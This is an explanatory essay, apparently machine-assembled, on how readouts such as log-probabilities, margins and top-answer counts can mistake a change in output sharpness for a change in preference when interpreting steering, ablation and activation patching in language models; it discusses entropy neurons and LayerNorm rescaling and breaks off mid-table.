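# Log-probability and discrete-choice measures of interventions on language models, and the softmax-temperature confound

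## From logits to a measurement: what each readout can and cannot tell

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To study how a model works, researchers often deliberately alter it and measure how those probabilities change. The alteration is called the intervention, and the quantity they take from the output to judge its effect is called the readout. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that researchers can easily treat the readout as an afterthought, although the wrong one can significantly change how they interpret the result.

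Readouts fall roughly into two families. A log-probability measure compares the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a chosen token, such as "Yes", with and without the intervention. A discrete-choice measure records only which answer the model gives and counts the flips, meaning the items on which the intervention changed the answer. Log-probabilities register small effects that a count of flips misses, but they also change when an intervention flattens the whole output distribution. Flattening raises the probability of unlikely tokens and lowers that of likely ones without changing their order. If the chosen token is unlikely, its log-probability rises, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model has come to favour it. The temperature confound is this mistake of taking a change in the distribution's sharpness for a change in what the model favours.

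### Logits, softmax and temperature

For each prompt the network computes a final vector of numbers, and a large matrix turns that vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, sets out this path step by step because his own readout sits at the end of it. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function converts logits z into probabilities p:

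pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Taking logarithms gives log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Z, where Z is the sum in the denominator and is the same for all tokens. Adding a constant to every logit therefore raises zᵢ and log Z by the same amount and changes no probability. Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's cancels log Z and leaves the difference of their logits, which is the margin. Researchers can therefore compute margins from log-probabilities alone, which is useful because many commercial interfaces return only those. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this equivalence to recover how models spread their ratings over a scale from 0 to 5.

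A single log-probability keeps its log Z, and so depends on every other logit in the vocabulary. The confound enters there. (Log-probabilities come in nats. One nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability.)

Most users know temperature as a setting for generated text, where low values give predictable wording and high values more varied wording. Mathematically it divides all logits by one positive number before the softmax. It is more convenient to write the operation as a multiplication by β, the inverse of the temperature, which measures the sharpness of the distribution:

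pᵢ = exp(βzᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ)

As β goes to zero, the token probabilities become equal, and as β grows without limit, the top token's probability goes to 1. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that entropy (H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), the usual measure of a distribution's spread, never rises as β rises. Its slope with respect to β is −β times the variance of the logits under the model's own probabilities, a formula also derived in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024). The argmax, the token with the highest score, is the same at every β because multiplying the logits by a positive number preserves their order.

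Economists interpret β in a way that makes the difficulty clear. In Daniel McFadden's discrete-choice models, each option has a fixed utility plus a random disturbance, and a person chooses the option with the highest total. If the disturbances follow a type I extreme value distribution, the choice frequencies are exactly a softmax. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies this to language models, treating logits as the utilities and temperature as the scale of the disturbances. Doubling all the utilities therefore has the same effect on choice frequencies as halving the noise. If a model answers "A" more consistently after an intervention, it may have a stronger preference for A or may just be less noisy, and we can't tell which from the choice frequencies for a single pair of options.

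### What researchers do to the model

Interventions inside the network can change the sharpness of the output distribution even when the temperature setting stays fixed. This is possible with all the common interventions.

Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations at some layer. In the version Braun studied, the vector is the average difference in activations between prompts ending in the wanted answer and the same prompts ending in the opposite answer, and a multiplier sets its strength. In activation patching, the researcher saves activations while the model processes one prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and writes them over the corresponding activations while it processes another, such as "The Colosseum is in", then looks at the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". Ablation overwrites activations with zeros or with their average. Fine-tuning and compression change the weights, while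 rewording the prompt changes only the input. A logit bias bypasses the model's internal computation and adds a number directly to the logits of chosen tokens.

### How sharpness moves a log-probability

With β in place, the log-probability of a token is log pᵢ = βzᵢ − log Z(β). The slope of log Z with respect to β is the average of all logits, each weighted by its current probability. Call that average μ. Then

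d log pᵢ / dβ = zᵢ − μ, where μ = Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ

Sharpening raises the probability of every token whose logit is above the probability-weighted mean and lowers the probability of every token below it. Flattening does the reverse. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) reaches the same result using temperature τ. The slope of a token's log-probability with respect to τ is (μ − zᵢ)/τ², where zᵢ is the token's logit and μ is the weighted mean. Neither formula has a term for what the token means.

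The formula can also be written in terms of log-probabilities. At β = 1, zᵢ − μ equals log pᵢ + H, where H is the entropy of the distribution. Sharpening therefore raises a token's probability if its log-probability is above −H, and flattening raises it if its log-probability is below −H. The further the log-probability is from −H, the larger the effect. For example, a word with a log-probability of −10, about one chance in 22,000, has a slope of −8 in a position where the entropy is 2 nats. An intervention that flattens the distribution from β = 1 to β = 0.9 adds about 0.8 nats to that word's log-probability, which more than doubles its probability. Experiments that look for a small rise in a rare word's probability are therefore more exposed to the confound than experiments on a choice between two likely answers.

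A vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 illustrates this. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probability-weighted mean logit is 0.665 × 2 + 0.245 × 1 = 1.575, so only the first token's logit is above it.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |
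| Log-probability of the second token | −1.18 | −1.41 | −2.14 |
| Margin, first over second | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Entropy in nats | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Top answer | first | first | first |

Halving β raises the second token's log-probability by about 0.23 nats, which increases its probability by about a quarter but doesn't change its rank. The third token's log-probability rises by 0.73 nats, which roughly doubles its probability. An experimenter who had chosen either token as the target would have a positive result. Doubling β doubles the margin between the first two tokens, from 1 to 2, and the answer again stays the same.

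The drift can reverse direction as β increases, because μ increases too. With logits of 2, 1.5 and 0, the second token's probability rises from one third at β = 0 to 0.363 at β = 0.5, then falls to 0.265 at β = 2.

Averages over many questions have the same problem. Mattei and Loureiro point out that a change of temperature can shift the average share of each class in ways its effect on single items would not suggest. Suppose a model gives "Acceptable" a probability of 0.1 on nine questions and 0.9 on a tenth, with the rest going to "Unacceptable". The mean is 0.18. At β = 0.5 the nine questions move to 0.25 and the tenth to 0.75, so the mean becomes 0.30. The model appears twelve percentage points more permissive, although none of its verdicts has changed. Lopsided sets like this are common enough. In *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgements in three models, 59% of the benchmark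 items had a probability of "Acceptable" below 0.1.

Deliberately varying the temperature also changes a model's probabilities without changing its answers. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) applied a range of temperatures to the option logits of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy could not change, and the study leaves it out of the results. An uncertainty estimate based on perplexity, which is the exponential of an average negative log-probability, was highly sensitive to temperature. Low temperatures made the models overconfident, and high ones produced sets of candidate answers too large to be informative.

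Mattei and Loureiro give a reason to single out sharpness among the many ways a distribution can change. They prove a theorem about linear rules, which compute each new logit as a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant. The only such rules that preserve the top answer for every possible set of logits multiply all logits by one positive factor and add a common shift. The softmax removes the shift, so a change of sharpness is the only linear change to the logits that can move probabilities throughout a dataset and is guaranteed to leave every answer unchanged. An intervention deep in a network need not act linearly on the logits, however, and a factor that varies from prompt to prompt also preserves the answers. Mattei and Loureiro also restate an older result that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the rescaled one is closest to the original. So if all one knows is that an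 intervention changed the entropy, a change of sharpness is the smallest change that would account for it, which makes it a reasonable thing to rule out first.

### The readouts compared

The table compares eight readouts under three changes to the output. The push adds c to the target token's logit and leaves all other logits unchanged.

| Readout | Constant added to all logits | All logits multiplied by β | Push of c on the target |
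|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target | unchanged | changes, up or down | rises, by an amount that depends on the starting point |
| Log-probability of the target | unchanged | changes, up or down | rises by less than c |
| Margin of the target over another token | unchanged | multiplied by β, sign unchanged | rises by exactly c |
| Probability renormalised over the listed options | unchanged | changes, order unchanged | rises |
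| KL divergence from the original output | zero | above zero | above zero |
| Rank of the target | unchanged | unchanged | improves only if the target overtakes a token |
| Argmax answer | unchanged | unchanged | changes only if c exceeds the target's distance from the top |
| Sampled answer | same frequencies | frequencies change | target comes up more often |

Probability is the most familiar readout and the hardest to compare across items. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending only on the baseline. Log-probability tracks the change in the logit closely for rare tokens but poorly for likely ones. If the target token starts at probability p, adding c to its logit raises its log-probability by c − log(1 + p(eᶜ − 1)). Adding 2 therefore raises the log-probability by 1.94 nats for a token at 1%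 but by 0.09 nats for a token at 90%. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) interpreted a learned set of logit biases by scoring each token by its average realised shift in log-probability rather than by the bias itself, because the same bias produces a different shift after every prefix.

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2 chat models to complete a factual statement but forbade them to say the correct word. Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22 but raises its log-probability by only 0.01 nats, so they used log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), instead. They proved that adding c to one logit raises that token's log-odds by exactly c nats from any starting point. On this scale, forbidding the correct word cut its odds by a factor of more than a thousand on average. However,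 log-odds also change with the sharpness of the distribution. In the three-token example, lowering β from 1 to 0.4 turns the top token's odds from favourable to unfavourable, with a probability of 0.47, even though it remains the top token.

The margin has become the standard compromise. It doesn't change when all logits rise equally, and when an intervention pushes one option's logit up relative to the other's, it changes by the full size of the push. *Rule vs. Consequence* uses a version of it because shifts in probability are negligible on items where the probability is already tiny. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines the steerability of a behaviour as the slope of the average margin against the strength of the steering vector. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several readouts, and they trust the margin most where the readouts disagree.

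Multiplying all the logits by a common factor β changes the margin. If β falls from 1 to 0.9, a margin of −5 becomes −4.5 and a margin of −0.2 becomes −0.18. The margin changes most on items where it was already furthest from zero, and these are the items for which researchers turn from probabilities to margins. Only the sign of the margin is unchanged by both a common shift and a common factor, and the sign is already a discrete readout of which token has the higher logit.

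A change in sharpness alone is guaranteed to preserve the sign of a margin only when each side is a single token. *Rule vs. Consequence* pools four spellings on each side ("Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes" against their opposites), adds up the probabilities within each group and compares the logarithms of the sums. This is a sensible way to catch variants, but sharpness alone can change the sign of a pooled margin. For example, if one side has a single token at 0.40 and the other has four tokens at 0.15 each, the second side leads by 0.60 to 0.40. At β = 2, the weights become 0.16 and 4 × 0.0225 = 0.09, so the first side leads. The risk of such a sign change is small when one spelling dominates each group, which may well be the usual case.

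The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) describes. Each position has its own log Z, and these terms do not all cancel when one compares two answers, so a change in β can reverse their order. Suppose one answer's tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and another's have 0.4 and 0.8. The second answer is more probable, at 0.32 to 0.30. If the alternatives to the first answer's second token are fifty tokens at 0.01 each, and the only alternative to the second answer's second token has probability 0.2, then doubling β at every position makes the first answer more probable, at 0.68 to 0.29.

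*Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) found that scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model rates a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical near-copy, depended heavily on temperature when the score summed log-probabilities over the sentence. The effect was worst in comparisons between models of different types and sizes. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising β at each step can even increase the entropy of the whole text. This happens over part of the range in their toy model of two-token texts, because a more predictable first token leads more often to a position where the second is close to a coin toss.

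Renormalising over the listed options discards the probability the model gave to every other answer. With two options, the result is the margin passed through an S-shaped curve, so it changes with sharpness as the margin does, but also saturates. An interface may return only the most likely tokens, so some options can be missing. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* gave any missing digit the smallest log-probability on the returned list, which slightly overstates the missing digits' probabilities and therefore the model's uncertainty.

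KL divergence measures how far the new distribution is from the old one over the whole vocabulary. It detects any kind of change but doesn't identify which kind occurred.

Rank and argmax are unaffected by sharpness, but they are less sensitive to small effects. In the three-token example, raising the second token's logit by 0.9 cuts its deficit from 1 to 0.1 without changing the answer, while raising it by 1.1 flips the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda object to discrete readouts in exploratory work for this reason. A behaviour usually has many contributors, and a threshold makes most of them look irrelevant and one look decisive, merely because that one happened to cross the threshold.

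Counting answers protects against the confound only if the researcher counts top answers. Answers drawn at random from the output occur at rates set by their probabilities, which change with β. The second token in the example is drawn 24% of the time at β = 1 and 31% of the time at β = 0.5. Given enough draws, this difference would show up as an effect in a tally of changed answers. With roughly 400 draws in each condition, it would be about twice its standard error.

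### Push, bias and sharpness

Suppose an experiment reports only that the log-probability of the target rose by 0.23 nats after the intervention. At least three different events could have produced this increase.

The intervention may have raised the logit of the target specifically, which is usually the hypothesis. It may have raised the logit of one answer word regardless of the question, so that "Yes" or "B" gains on every item. Or it may have flattened the distribution. The three-token example, with the second token as target, shows how far we can distinguish these effects from a single output.

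| | Probabilities | Margin, first over second | Margin, second over third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1 | 1 |
| Push of 0.31 on the second token | 0.610, 0.307, 0.083 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| β halved | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The target, the second token, ends at 0.307 in both cases. Its margin against the leader also shrinks in both, so switching from log-probability to that margin would not distinguish them. The third token does, because the push widens the target's lead over it while flattening narrows that lead. A control token applies this idea. It is a token that the intervention should not favour, and its movement allows an estimate of β. KL divergence from the original is about 0.01 nats for the push and 0.06 for the flattening, so flattening changes the distribution more even though it reflects no preference for any particular token.

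The table has no separate row for a bias towards an answer word because, on a single question, it produces the same numbers as a push. The researcher can distinguish the two only by asking another question. One of the datasets that Braun used includes a choice between 100 dollars after a week, labelled (A), and 10 dollars now, labelled (B). An intervention meant to make the model short-sighted should raise "B" here and "A" once the labels are swapped, whereas a bias towards the letter B raises "B" both times. The effect of this bias cancels out over a set with balanced labels, but over an unbalanced set it looks like a change of attitude. Braun reports, from earlier work by Tan and colleagues, that steering is unreliable partly because models favour particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No", even when the data used to build the steering vector are balanced. For yes-or-no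 questions, the researcher can invert the question instead of swapping labels, or ask an unrelated control question for which the hypothesis predicts no change.

A change in sharpness is hardest to detect when there are only two options, because each item gives only one margin. If that margin goes from −2 to −1, a push of 1 and a halving of β explain the change equally well. Comparing items with different starting margins can distinguish the two. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives that, under its assumptions, steering by a strength m adds a·m to the log-odds between two concepts, where the constant a does not depend on the starting log-odds. A change in sharpness instead adds (β − 1) times the starting margin. An item that started at +2 would therefore go to +3 under the push but to +1 under the halving of β. The informative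 items are those whose starting margins have the opposite sign, and a dataset on which the model nearly always gives the same answer at baseline has few of them.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the most common way researchers make this mistake with margins. In activation patching, the unpatched run often puts high probability on the wrong answer, so the margin of the right answer over the wrong one starts well below zero. Any patch that damages the model indiscriminately pushes the output towards uniform and takes probability from the wrong answer. The margin then rises, as it would if the patch had restored some knowledge. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately, and I think this check is indispensable when a margin rises from −4 to −2.

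The same two authors also make a serious argument that the danger is rare. A transformer's final vector is a sum of contributions from its components, so a component can easily add 1 to a margin but cannot easily multiply the margin by 1.5. If that were always true, pushes and biases would be the only events worth worrying about. But they qualify the argument with "up to layer norm", the step that rescales the summed vector before it becomes logits. Because of this step, a component that makes the sum longer without favouring any token changes the scale of all the logits together, and so alters β.

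## Neurons that change a model's confidence but not its answer

Heimersheim and Nanda argued that a component can add to a margin but cannot easily multiply it, with one exception, the normalisation of the final vector. Trained language models contain neurons that work mainly through this step, and *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) named them entropy neurons. Raising the activation of one such neuron in GPT-2 increased the entropy of the output but left the order of the tokens largely intact, which the paper compares to raising the temperature by hand.

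### How an entropy neuron works

A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward layer. Its activation is a number that multiplies a fixed vector of output weights, and the layer adds the result to the running sum that becomes the network's final vector. Most neurons in the last layer directly raise some tokens' logits and lower others. An entropy neuron instead adds a vector with a large norm that has almost no direct effect on the logits.

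It can do this because the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, called the unembedding, responds much more to some directions than to others. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix scales it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this to GPT-2 Small, whose final vector has 768 dimensions. The singular values drop almost to zero around the 755th, so about a dozen directions barely affect the logits. Together they form what the paper calls an effective null space. This is surprising because a matrix that maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits could preserve all 768 dimensions. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to this null space.

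Before the final vector x reaches the unembedding, it passes through LayerNorm:

LN(x) = g · (x − m)/s + b

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and g and b are learned weights and offsets, one per entry. The standard deviation is proportional to the length, or norm, of the centred vector x − m, so a longer centred vector has a larger divisor. Llama and Qwen models use a variant called RMSNorm, which also divides by a measure of length but doesn't subtract the mean.

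Suppose the centred vector has length 4 and lies entirely in directions that the unembedding uses. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 3 in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. The two vectors are perpendicular, so the new length is √(16 + 9) = 5. The divisor grows by a factor of 5/4 and, apart from the fixed contribution of b, all the logits shrink to 0.8 of their former values. This changes β from 1 to 0.8. In the three-token example, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1.6, 0.8 and 0, and the probabilities go from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.606, 0.272 and 0.122.

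The logits shrink only when the vector grows in directions that the unembedding ignores. If an intervention multiplied the whole centred vector by 1.25, LayerNorm would divide the factor out again and the logits would stay the same. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* also describes a neuron with the opposite effect, which makes the LayerNorm divisor smaller and lowers the entropy when it activates.

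### Ablating the neurons

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons act through LayerNorm. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average over a dataset (mean ablation) and measured the change in loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. They did this once with LayerNorm recomputing its divisor and once with the divisor held at its original value. The difference between the two results is the part of the effect that passes through rescaling. Over 25,600 tokens, 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small showed no significant difference. The difference was substantial for six entropy neurons, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained once the divisor was fixed.

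They then mean-ablated neurons in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B over 4,000 tokens. For each neuron, they plotted the change in entropy against how often the model's top prediction changed. Ablating a distinct group of neurons changed the entropy substantially but rarely changed the top prediction. This plot is the clearest sign that the confound can arise inside a trained model, because an experimenter who ablated one of these neurons would find a large effect on log-probabilities but almost none on the number of changed predictions. The same analyses gave broadly consistent results in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B.

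A more drastic test is to remove LayerNorm. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a constant, one block at a time, fine-tuning the model as they went. Even the largest GPT-2 lost little accuracy in predicting text. The entropy neurons kept their long output weights and still wrote mostly to the null space, but the divisor no longer grew with the length of the final vector.

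In the original GPT-2 Medium, mean-ablating the top three of these neurons together cut entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, the same ablation changed neither measurably. A control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorm showed a weaker version of the original effect, so fine-tuning alone explains some of the weakening but not why the effect disappeared. Baroni and colleagues report that ablation in GPT-2 XL made confidence "increase rather than decrease", unlike in the smaller models. But the drop in entropy they found in GPT-2 Medium is also an increase in confidence, so the direction of the XL result is unclear.

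The average loss can barely change while the log-probabilities that an experimenter measures on particular questions change a good deal. In a well-trained model, the slope of the log-probability with respect to β is close to zero when averaged over all the correct tokens in a corpus. Otherwise, rescaling the logits would have lowered the loss, and training would probably have found that rescaling. On single tokens, the slope can be large in either direction. Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern in neurons that lower confidence, which increased the loss where the model was right and decreased it where the model was wrong.

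Removing LayerNorm also made the model's predictions sharper overall. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and the model became overconfident. The silenced neurons do not explain all the effects of removing LayerNorm. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the fine-tuned control for GPT-2 Small, the control's entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

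### Self-repair through rescaling

Rescaling also affects experiments on ordinary components. When researchers ablate an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), the output often changes less than the head's own contribution, because later parts of the network compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied this compensation, called self-repair, across several families of models in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head adds to that logit without passing through later components. If the replacement reduces the direct effect by 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

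They had expected later attention heads and feed-forward layers to do nearly all of this, but LayerNorm did some of it. Let S be the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it. If the ablated head has nothing downstream of it except the final LayerNorm, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

A head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the sum, so removing it usually shortens the final vector. The LayerNorm divisor then falls from S to a smaller S′, which amplifies everything that remains. If the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the rescaling adds 15 × 0.02 = 0.30 and removing the head subtracts 0.5 × 1.02 = 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has compensated for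 its removal.

Rushing and Nanda studied one head of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it mattered most. When they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, LayerNorm's divisor shrank on about 91% of these tokens. It shrank on 99% when they used the head's average output instead, and on all of them when they used zeros. Zeroing the output of another head in the last layer, where only LayerNorm could compensate, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

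The share of self-repair that LayerNorm accounts for is uncertain. Rushing and Nanda measure LayerNorm's contribution as a percentage of the head's direct effect on each token, cap the values between 0 and 100%, and get an average of about 30%. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair itself, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored 60% of a head's effect, for instance, 30% of the direct effect would be half of the self-repair. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate. To limit self-repair through LayerNorm, they suggest avoiding zero ablation or freezing the LayerNorm divisor during the ablation.

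Baroni and colleagues report the error in a common shortcut that estimates each attention head's contribution to the correct logit while treating the LayerNorm divisor as fixed. In GPT-2 Small, these estimates missed the true direct effect by about 49% of its average size. Without LayerNorm the error was zero, so all of it came from rescaling. Both results concern single logits, and rescaling usually changes the margin between two logits by less. The factor of 1.02 that added 0.30 to a logit of 15 adds only 0.04 to a margin of 2.

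### Lengthening steered activations

Adding a steering vector also changes an activation's length, or norm, along with its direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates the two changes in seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Aparin and Gaintseva first tested whether direction or norm carries information about concepts such as truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Simple classifiers trained on activations did about as well when every activation was rescaled to the same norm, while classifiers given only the norm performed near chance.

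They then rotated activations three quarters of the way through the network towards a concept's direction, until the cosine of the angle between them reached a chosen target. Keeping that angle fixed, they multiplied the activations' length by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. They measured the semantic effect by multiple-choice accuracy on a truthfulness test and by the share of generated texts that were positive or non-toxic. They measured damage to the model by its perplexity on ordinary encyclopaedia text, divided by the unsteered model's perplexity.

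| Target cosine | Perplexity ratio, original length | Perplexity ratio, length × 1.2 | Range of the semantic measure over the four lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.19 points |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 0.51 points |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 0.67 points |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 2.49 points |

At the strongest setting, lengthening the activations by a fifth cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, a gain of roughly 0.6 nats of log-probability per token. The semantic measure moved by at most 2.5 percentage points across all lengths, so length appears to matter much more when the intervention is judged by perplexity.

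At the strongest setting, though, the contrast is weaker than it looks. The gain in the semantic measure roughly doubled with length, from only 2.3 points at the shortest to 4.8 at the longest. The model was also badly damaged, with perplexity more than 80 times normal even at best. A target of 0.5 gives a cleaner comparison, since the gain stayed between 6.7 and 7.3 points while perplexity fell by more than a fifth. Under weak steering, the extra length didn't help at all.

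Lengthening the vector also isn't a pure change of temperature, because a quarter of the network still follows. In the usual transformer design, each later layer normalises its own input, so it receives the same direction as before, but its output is now smaller relative to the lengthened vector and contributes less. Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesise instead that a longer vector leaves more room for information other than the steered concept. They also found that when they steered by adding one fixed vector, as most researchers do, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference to perplexity or to the semantic measure. A change of norm in the middle of a network is a reason to check whether the sharpness of the output has changed, but it doesn't establish that it has.

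### What this does to a log-probability readout

Suppose an intervention adds a vector half as long as the final vector and perpendicular to it, in directions that the unembedding ignores. This makes the final vector 12% longer and lowers β to about 0.89, roughly the flattening that more than doubled a rare word's probability in the earlier example. Nearly every other token's log-probability also changes, but the computation that decided between the candidate answers and its result stay the same.

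Interventions on earlier layers can also cause this. Stolfo and colleagues studied induction heads, which are attention heads that detect a repeated passage and continue it. These heads also drive entropy neurons, which make the model less confident about the continuation and so limit the loss when a confident prediction is wrong. Ablating an induction head therefore removes both its support for copying and some of this reduction in confidence. The measured change in the repeated token's log-probability is only the sum of these two effects, since the first lowers the log-probability and the second tends to raise it if that token is still the most likely.

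### When the answer does change

Entropy neurons do not act exactly like a softmax temperature, because ablating them sometimes changes the model's top token. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that contradict what the models had learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They then mean-ablated the entropy neurons, twelve of them in Phi-1.5, and always took the top token as output. When Phi-1.5 had originally given the answer it had learned, it switched to the false one in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.2% after random neurons were ablated. When it had originally given neither answer, it switched to the false one in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3%. In Llama-3-8B, switches from neither answer to the false one reached 6.2%.

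A change in sharpness cannot alter the top token, so these flips must come from some other effect of the neurons. They are rare, but more common than with most random sets of neurons. In Phi-1.5, the overall share of prompts on which the source of the answer changed was in the top 1% of the shares produced by 100 random sets. The evidence was weaker in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, where the share was at about the 91st and 92nd percentiles.

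Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, suggests one way such flips could happen. Xu altered the final vector of ten models along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least, with the normalisation divisor held fixed. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, yet on average they changed the predicted distribution several times as much. This is because the leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the", differ from each other along these directions, although most of the vocabulary does not. A small change along them can therefore switch which token ranks first when the top candidates are close.

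The two findings are compatible because Xu considered a wider band of directions than the effective null space of Stolfo and colleagues, which covered only about 1 to 2% of the dimensions. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Still, writing to weakly amplified directions may change more than the sharpness of the distribution.

Stolfo and colleagues also identified token frequency neurons, which change confidence differently. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, which moves the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. When such a neuron becomes more active, it can raise the logits of common tokens relative to rare ones at every position, changing margins as well as log-probabilities. Estimating β alone would not remove this shift.

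### Evidence from larger models

The arithmetic of the final normalisation is the same at any model size, and virtually all large language models include it. But the evidence that trained neurons use it comes from small and medium-sized open models. The largest model in which Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons has 7 billion parameters, and the largest that Tighidet and colleagues studied has 8 billion. Researchers have removed LayerNorm only from models up to the size of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion.

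The only results here from a much larger model are Aparin and Gaintseva's for Llama-3.1-70B. At the strongest setting, lengthening the model's activations by a fifth cut the perplexity ratio from 453 to 282, a slightly smaller improvement than the average over all seven models. But that experiment concerned the length of activations before the last quarter of the network and did not examine entropy neurons.

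## Activation patching: probability, logit difference and share of answers changed

Researchers use activation patching to find the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, and the parts they find depend partly on which measure they use. The debate over measures has mostly concerned effects too small to change an answer. It also matters for sharpness, because the measures that best detect small effects also change when all the logits are rescaled.

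### One experiment, step by step

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied GPT-2 Small using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The correct completion is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Each experiment took three runs of the model.

In the clean run, the model processes the sentence and the researchers save the output of every attention head. In the corrupted run, it processes the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary", so the right completion becomes "John". In the patched run, it processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researchers replace one head's output with the one saved from the clean run. If this shifts the model's prediction back towards "Mary", that head probably carries information about which name to choose. Zhang and Nanda repeated the patched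 run for every head and averaged the results over 500 sentences.

The readout enters only at the end, when the researchers compare the patched run with the corrupted one. They can subtract the two probabilities of "Mary", or they can use the margin of "Mary" over "John", which this literature calls the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda normalise the change in the margin:

effect = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

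An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean margin in full.

Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −2.1 after the patch. The normalised effect is 1.4/7 = 0.2. If the two names share nearly all the probability, the patch raises the probability of "Mary" by 8 percentage points, from 3% to 11%. The model still answers "John", so the patch does not add to the share of answers changed.

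Zhang and Nanda also restored the outputs of four heads in GPT-2 Small together, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found to signal which name is repeated. This brought back the whole margin, with an effect of 1.04. When they corrupted the sentence by adding random noise to the repeated name's embedding (the vector that represents it at the input) instead of swapping the name, the same patch had an effect of only 0.49. They suspect that noise takes the model outside the conditions it was trained for and breaks the mechanism they want to study, so they recommend swapping names where possible.

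### What probability singles out and what it misses

The readout can also change which part of a sentence appears to matter. Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, mainly in feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda examined this with 145 pairs of factual prompts. They corrupted the subject and restored five neighbouring feed-forward layers at one token position, repeating this across layers and positions. They then summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the same sum for the middle subject tokens.

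| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by margin |
|---|---|---|
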